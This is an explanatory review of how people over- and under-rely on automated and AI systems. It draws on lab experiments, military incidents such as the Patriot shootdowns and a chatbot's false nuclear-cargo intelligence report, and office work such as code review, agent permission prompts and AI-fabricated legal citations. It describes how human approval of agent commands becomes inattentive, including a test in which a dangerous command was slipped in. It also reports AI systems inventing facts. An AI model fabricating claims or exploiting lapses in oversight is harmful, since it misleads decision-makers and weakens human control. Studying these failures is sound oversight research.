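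Those controllers could do the task well without the alert and could see the aircraft for themselves. The fraud reviewer has to open a file to see a fraud, and eleven of every twelve flags she gets are false. She has far stronger reasons to start ignoring alerts, so the controllers' good record may not extend to her.

### Preferring the algorithm to a person

Other experiments found the reverse of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and gave them advice. Everyone in a given experiment got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the weight experiment, people moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they thought it came from people.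 They showed the same preference when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers, when asked to predict the result, expected aversion.

Participants in these experiments had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' results. People seem to start with a fairly favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. An analyst may therefore trust a classifier more than an unknown colleague but still trust himself most.

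A weight of 45 per cent may be too low, even among those who appreciated the algorithm, because the best estimate lies close to the algorithm's if the algorithm is much more accurate than the person. People can therefore prefer algorithmic to human advice and still give both too little weight.

Logg and colleagues also compared ordinary participants with professionals who worked on US national security and made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which lowered their accuracy. This is one of the clearest cases of expertise leading to under-reliance, although some of the tasks, such as guessing a stranger's weight, were outside the professionals' field.

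In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. A harmless shadow can look like a tumour to both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

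### What pushes people one way or the other

In *Humans Rely More on Algorithms than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked online participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. Participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from other people, and the gap grew as the task got harder. Relying more on an algorithm for harder tasks is sensible if it handles them better than people do. But if haze or poor light impairs both, people will rely more on the system just when it becomes less accurate.

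Earlier research cited by von Felten and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own ability relied too little on AI. Low confidence doesn't guarantee good judgment either, because a novice may be unable to spot a wrong answer. In a nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, over-reliance was most common among people with only a little general knowledge of AI.

The effect of high stakes is less clear. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In one, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, people trusted AI less than human advice when the risk was high, but their behaviour changed less than their stated trust. The risk was part of an experimental scenario. Real risk may lead people to check more carefully, but also to follow the system so that they can defend the decision afterwards.

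Shaw and Nave found that time pressure does not necessarily increase reliance, even though it removes the chance to check advice. Asking a chatbot and reading its answer also takes time, so a person with 30 seconds may guess instead. When advice is already on the screen, as with the reviewer's flags, following it takes no extra time. Time pressure would then be more likely to increase reliance, so a result from a chatbot that people had to consult may not apply.

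The timing of errors also matters. Research on first impressions, which von Felten and colleagues also cite, found that people who see a system perform well at first over-rely on it later. An early error should have the opposite effect, since people have not yet seen the system do well. Suppose two analysts use the same classifier on the same 100 images in different orders, and it makes ten errors. An analyst who sees most of the errors in the first twenty images may stop using it, while one who sees most of them in the last twenty may have stopped checking by then. The first could underestimate the classifier's accuracy as much as the second overestimates it, even though its record over the 100 images is the same.

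Errors also do not always reduce reliance as much as they reduce trust. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Fike and colleagues, trust ratings fell modestly after participants saw the AI make errors, but reliance fell even less. This seems to conflict with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues. One plausible explanation is that people find it easy to reject a fallible system when they must choose whether to use it at all, but once it is running, they need a separate effort to reject each piece of advice. This explanation still needs a direct test, because only some of the six studies measured behaviour after errors and none formally tested whether reliance tracked the system's accuracy.

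### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

These errors can cancel the benefit of combining a person with an AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared the combination with the better of the two alone using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The pooled g was −0.23, which means that the typical combination performed at about the 41st percentile of the results from the better of the two alone.

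| Experiments | Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All | The better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | The better of person and AI | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | The better of person and AI | 0.19 |
| AI more accurate than the person | The better of person and AI | −0.54 |
| Person more accurate than the AI | The better of person and AI | 0.46 |
| All | The person alone | 0.64 |

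People working with an AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall occurred mostly where the AI alone was better than the person. For example, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, specialists were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Probably, people who are good at a task can tell more easily when the AI is wrong, while weaker performers overrule it when it is right.

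The result for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, is more tentative because its confidence interval includes zero and only about one result in ten came from such tasks. However, the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Someone drafting a report with an AI can combine good parts of their own work and the AI's, but when deciding whether to block or release a payment, they have to choose one option. Most of the experiments were done before today's language models were in wide use, so their results apply more to classifiers than to current chatbots.

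The relevant row depends on what an organisation could do instead. If the AI could lawfully and safely decide alone, the right comparison is with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and adding a person may lower accuracy. If a person has to decide in any case, as with most uses of force, the comparison with the person alone is more relevant, and by that measure the AI usually helps. Results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system.

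*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the disappointing average was partly due to how the experiments were run. It reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that in most of them, participants were not told after each case whether they had been right. The human–AI combination did better in experiments that gave this feedback. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that feedback caused the improvement. The finding is consistent with Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants who received pay and feedback became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

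This is a serious limit for operators who rarely learn outcomes. They can work with a system for years and get less useful feedback than a volunteer gets in twenty minutes. The reviewer may hear within days that she blocked an honest customer, because the customer complains, but a fraud she released may not be discovered for months. An analyst may never find out whether a distant truck was military.

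### From online volunteers to trained operators

Online experiments can show whether changing the advice changes behaviour, but volunteers usually have little skill at the task, little to lose and no history with the system. These limitations seem to matter more than whether the experiment is run online or in a laboratory. Shaw and Nave found effects of similar size in their laboratory and online samples, although both groups answered the same seven puzzles.

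Professionals also make both kinds of error. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine relied too much on a warning display, while the national security forecasters gave good advice too little weight. Radiologists have made both errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

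Experience reduced the harm in that study, but the drop was still large. Experience does not always help, either. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. A skilled operator is more likely to recognise a wrong answer, but only if they check it, and long experience with reliable equipment can make checking seem unnecessary.

The error rates in these experiments are the hardest part to apply to real work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 per cent of events and the Wharton chatbot on about half of the questions, while many workplace systems fail far less often. Their operators will make fewer wrong decisions in total, but they may miss a larger share of the system's errors, because they get little practice at spotting them and have good reason to expect none. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore overstate how often people make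 wrong decisions at work and understate how likely they are to miss any one error.

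## What happened in military use

The military cases are useful because the operators were professionals, their systems were usually right and their mistakes could kill people. These cases are harder to interpret than experiments, in which researchers decide when the advice will be wrong. In war, investigators have to work out afterwards what a system showed and why people acted on it.

### Two allied jets over Iraq

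Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied jets. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, took part in the Army's later study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in more crowded skies, where its rules for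 classifying objects are more likely to fail. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came home confident in it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody.

In the first incident, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This does not fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18, so it presumably refers to the Tornado. In principle, operators could judge a radar track from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic "friend or foe" signal. But a missile leaves little time for that,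 and their training had emphasised what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". If a person did confirm the shot, this was a clear case of over-reliance on the system.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that his batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher fires by itself. The first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker, finding no ballistic missile, homed in on the F/A-18.

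An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at a plane.

Excessive trust, the usual explanation for both shootdowns, fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general in charge of air-defence artillery complained of "unwarranted trust in automation". But by the time of the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders already trusted automatic fire less and had added a human check. The check failed because the man responsible for it misunderstood what his order would do. He believed the false track but had not decided to shoot at it. More scepticism of Patriot might not have helped him if he still did not know which mode it was in.

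Conditions had also changed. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automatic operation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, but the coalition soon controlled the sky and most of what flew there was its own. With fewer real missiles in the air, a larger share of Patriot's missile warnings would have been false. Breaking Defense reports that two of Patriot's 11 launches in 2003 brought down allied aircraft. An operator who had learned to trust Patriot under heavy Scud attack would have needed to trust its missile warnings much less in 2003, even if the system itself had not changed.

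### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, on its warships. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare how the two services use their systems.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic mode | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless an operator stops it | The same |
| Official preference | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour human decisions |
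| Identifying a track | Crews learned to react fast and trust the system | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Attitude to faults | Little practice in questioning the system before 2003 | A 1991 manual warned that "friend or foe" equipment may malfunction |
| Best-known disaster | Two allied jets in 2003, three dead | An Iranian airliner in 1988, nearly 300 dead |

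The USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, after its crew reported it as a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

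Judged by its outcome, this was under-reliance, because Aegis was right and the crew acted against its output. Whether distrust was the cause is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so they may have misread it, or never taken it in while fighting another battle. If nobody absorbed what Aegis showed, more trust in it would not have saved the airliner.

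Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how much its people rely on a machine, and that relying more on the person does not remove the danger. The first point is persuasive because the two systems have nearly the same functions, yet the services taught very different habits. But a handful of disasters, 15 years apart, cannot show which service had the safer approach. The Navy manual also dates from three years after Flight 655, so it may not describe what the *Vincennes* crew had learned.

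The manual's advice is only partly cautious. It tells sailors to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the aircraft does not give the correct "friend or foe" reply. An operator can therefore end up shooting whether they trust or doubt the equipment.

Hawley draws a harsher lesson from Patriot, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision from people who watch a screen for hours while nothing happens and then have perhaps a minute to understand an emergency. The Army has since added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

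### A chatbot's claim in a standard report

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the US military had prepared to act against a Chinese ship that spring, during the US war with Iran, because of an intelligence report based on a chatbot's mistake. Shortage of time does not explain this case. The CNN account relies on unnamed sources.

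Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the error.

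Retellings of CNN's story disagree on some points. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations to four sources and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* to two. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes a chatbot that combined public information with secret signals intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied both. The second disagreement affects what the analyst could have checked. An analyst who had pasted in the evidence could compare the answer with it line by line, but a chatbot that searched government databases may have used material the analyst had never read.

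Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that no public information shows which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew the answer was wrong. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion of what a boarding might have led to.

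If the sources are right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a machine wrote it, can see the question and can ask for the evidence. The officers who received the report had none of these advantages. According to Ynetnews, it was a type of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Their trust came from earlier reports, in which they could assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence, and it may have been well calibrated to those reports.

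Rewriting can also remove doubt. Suppose a chatbot answers that an alloy on the manifest "could be consistent with" use in centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A standard report might have a line for cargo, which the model fills in as "centrifuge components". This turns a guess into a finding, even though it looks like tidying. The actual answer is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained such a hedge.

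An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had suggested that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge an AI that everyone thought all-knowing. The officers who planned the boarding may have had a simpler problem, in that they did not know an AI was involved. A trust questionnaire about chatbots would have revealed nothing about their reliance on this one. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, they would have known what to check. They had time to do so, since there was time to get aircraft into the air.

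CNN's sources also blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several thought younger analysts trusted AI too readily. These are impressions, and experiments offer only mixed evidence that experience protects people from automation bias.

### More targets than people can check

In targeting, the number of decisions often limits how carefully people can check each one. The best-known allegation is from April 2024, when Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent, and one recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target.

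The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that software helped analysts with targeting, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked the results. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief presents "rubber-stamping" in Gaza as something already observed, but the public evidence does not support that certainty. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected would resolve much of the dispute.

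The same article describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons. Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter and say people still validate targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 detections would take 67 hours to review, a very long week for one person. At 20 minutes each, they would take 4,000 hours, or 67 people working 60 hours a week. Most detections probably never become targets, so the real burden may be much smaller. But if detections double and staffing stays the same, reviewers must either spend half as long on each one or skip some.

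Time helps a reviewer only if he has other information to check against. Like the radiologists with their X-rays, an analyst who looks again at the classifier's image may make the same mistake. To find out that a "command post" is really a clinic, he may need an older photograph, a map of protected sites or a colleague who knows the town. He can look at a box in twenty seconds, but he can't find any of these in that time.

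The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The article relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

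Neither finding establishes that AI chose the school, or that an operator accepted an AI's recommendation to strike it. The suspicion is reasonable, because earlier press reports described this as the first war in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) also cites an analyst who expected the US to keep using Claude, Anthropic's language model, or another chatbot after its operations in Venezuela and Iran. But these reports don't show that AI was used in this particular strike. Even *Military Intelligence Is Increasingly Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bracing Views, an opinion newsletter hostile to these tools, calls AI's part in the school's destruction unclear.

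The same two failures could occur without AI. If an AI system did propose the target, a careful operator with an hour to check it could still have approved it, because the note was somewhere he might not have looked or could not access. The case can also support the use of AI, since software that showed the note to the right person might have prevented the strike.

### Warnings unheeded and systems left unused

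After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force, which had authority over the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but it might have kept a battery from stopping one in time.

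It is hard to call the Air Force's decision a mistake, because two of eleven launches had hit friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles seemed to be left. The longer-term policy is more open to question. Hawley wrote in 2017, 14 years later, that similar restrictions still applied, under conditions that could be quite different. But crews were still making the old errors in tests, so continued caution had some basis.

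People who did not operate Patriot also came to distrust it. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater danger to them than any Iraqi missile. One American pilot fired on a Patriot unit. Fear may have contributed, but Kahn and colleagues write that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

People sometimes ignore warnings for reasons that have little to do with distrust. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The stall warning sounded correctly, but the crew could not use it, just as the crew of the *Vincennes* could not use their system's correct output. Kahn and colleagues report that a flurry of other alerts made it very hard for the pilots to see what was happening.

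Operators can also hold a system back by supervising it too closely. Hawley warns that in a mass missile attack, people who insist on judging each engagement could be overwhelmed while the missiles land. Ukraine has accepted this argument for Octopus, an interceptor drone that, according to The Cipher Brief, can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one. Requiring approval could lead to the deaths of soldiers and civilians in a large attack. The argument is stronger when the targets are drones attacking a defended area than when they are people on the ground, because an error is less likely to kill a bystander. However, the Tornado's crew also died in what the rules treated as self-defence.

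It is harder to document cases where individual soldiers quietly don't use a system, because a unit that leaves a sensor in its box produces no accident report. Researchers have studied non-use more directly among fighter pilots, whose jets carry a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground.

### What incident records leave out

These cases, like those in the public database of AI incidents, seldom include correct reliance, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts. The Chinese ship case is one known near miss, and it may have involved a tool other than GenAI.mil. One of CNN's sources claimed that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but there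 is no public count, so the rate of serious errors could be very low or alarmingly high.

Under-reliance is even easier to miss. If an analyst dismisses a correct warning about a convoy and the convoy later attacks, the record may show only an enemy success. Accidents involving automated weapons, by contrast, attract attention before anyone knows the cause. After friendly fire brought down a jet in Kuwait in 2026, New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* linked it to the dispute over autonomous weapons, although automation's role was unclear.

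In the records, conduct also tends to be judged by its result. A Patriot crew that fires within seconds is judged to have done well if the target was a real missile, but to have trusted the machine too much if it was a friendly Tornado jet, though the crew may have followed the same drill in either case. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports that crews operating in automatic mode during the 1991 war nearly fired on friendly aircraft because of identification errors. No aircraft was lost that way, and the Army took the war as proof that the automatic mode worked.

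## What happened in office and software work

Much of the field evidence on AI at work comes from software development, because developers' tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and what happened to it afterwards. There is less evidence from other office work, and it comes mostly from surveys and public failures.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the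 Claude models of early 2025.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, predicting savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Developers could choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. If they had used it only where it saved time, they would not have been slower on average, so they probably used it on many tasks where it did not help. Some may have used it more than usual because they were taking part in a study of AI. Their mistake about its effect is still understandable, because a developer does each task once, either with AI allowed or without it, and never learns how long the alternative would have taken. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating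 speedup from AI" more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 produced different estimates, which METR (2026) published the following February.

| Developers | AI tools from | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
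| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have put people off. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

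The refusals show strong reliance, but not whether it is justified. Once staff will not work without a tool, the organisation can no longer measure how they would do alone, which makes it harder to tell what the tool contributes. This is another reason to test staff before introducing the tool.

Self-reports are no substitute for measuring productivity. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

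### More code than people can review

Faulty code can reach customers, so many teams have a second developer review each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer merged into that code per month.

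| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. However, developers chose when to adopt it, and other methods gave smaller estimates.

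Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed roughly 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the later 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Part of the decline was due to company policy rather than careless reviewers, because late in the study the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Approval without comment is also ambiguous, since a reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing to say. But the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had no more time to give.

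Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not increase as a share of all changes. Developers opened more bug fixes after AI-written changes than after others, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier overall. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

A stable number of reverts does not show that the remaining review was catching mistakes. Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and people notice and revert ten. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 60 but people now notice only one in six, they will still revert ten. He and colleagues also warn that reverts miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Stable reverts could equally have a more reassuring explanation, that the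 old reviews had caught few faults and the company lost little by dropping them. Deliberately planting faults would help distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", but that share was only about half even in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

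In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. But AI authorship alone does not make reviewers careless. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that reviewers commented more on the work of four out of five AI agents than on human work, even though agents' changes merged faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get through human review than the same author's other changes, after allowing for size.

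### From approving actions to approving whole runs

A reviewer sees code after it is written, but an agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, also needs permission while it works. A cautious operator approves each command. With more experience, the operator may approve a whole run in advance and step in only when something looks wrong.

The system then acts unless the operator stops it, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Over-reliance becomes a failure to intervene. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, training made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events. Under-reliance now means interrupting work that was going well or insisting on approving harmless steps.

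The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

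Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user can stop a bad command by refusing permission, while an experienced user who has approved the run has to interrupt it. That is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. Users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent of cases, and because they already had enough help in 7 per cent. The comparison may also overstate the effect of experience, because people who had bad results with the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in presenting that product as something people learn to trust.

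The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most requests for permission. According to the company, users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. The high approval rate does not show that users were careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9 per cent. The rejected plans may include sound ones that users turned down because they preferred another, so the 39 per cent is not a rate of detected errors.

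An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had seen at least 50 requests. This looks like complacency, although testers who click quickly may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner.

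The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. But a quarter of real interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A long series of mostly harmless requests seems to be weak protection against the rare dangerous one.

### Alerts in a security operations centre

Analysts in a security operations centre also review long series of mostly harmless items. The centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Monitoring software raises alerts, and an analyst closes each one as harmless or passes it on for investigation. AI can rank the alerts, summarise the evidence or close some of them by itself.

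Suppose an analyst has 600 alerts to review in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 48 seconds for each. Six are real attacks, and in her hurry she recognises four. The centre then introduces a model that closes 500 of the alerts, including one real attack. She now has almost five minutes for each of the remaining 100 and recognises all five attacks among them, so the centre catches five attacks instead of four, although no person saw the one the model dismissed. If managers then give her six times as many systems to watch, she is back to 48 seconds per alert. At her old detection rate, she would catch only about two-thirds of the attacks the model leaves her, and the centre would catch fewer attacks per system than it did before it had the model.

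Her feedback is as lopsided as the fraud reviewer's, because she is likely to hear about a harmless alert she passed on long before she hears about a real one she closed. She therefore learns to close more alerts and has little reason to doubt a model that does the same, even if both are missing attacks.

### Invented citations in a court filing

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated and misquoted legal authorities, some of them produced by AI (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, sent the judge a letter of apology.

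Several checks should have prevented this. The firm had policies and training requirements for AI use, but PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the firm admitted its people had not followed the policies. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, by Dietderich's account, the firm also did not properly review the citations. A secondary review inside the firm missed the errors too, and opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them. Dietderich learned of the problem a week after the filing, according to Above the Law (2026).

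Unlike an analyst looking at a distant truck, a lawyer can find out whether a case exists by looking it up, usually within minutes. The emergency may have left little time, but that hardly explains why two rounds of review failed at such a simple check. The second reviewer may have assumed that the first had checked the citations. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors either. Or the reviewer may not have known that AI had helped with the draft, and so looked for mistakes that lawyers usually make, such as weak arguments, rather than for nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyers, who had a strong incentive to find faults, had no reason to assume that anyone had checked the citations.

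Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Like other incident records, the database cannot show whether users became more careless. Many of the incidents involved small firms or people who represented themselves, but one also happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, which had money, rules and training.

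### What workers say about their own checking

Filings that end in an apology are exceptions. To learn about ordinary use, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in various office jobs (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). The participants gave 936 examples of tasks and reported whether they had thought critically during each one and how much effort it had taken.

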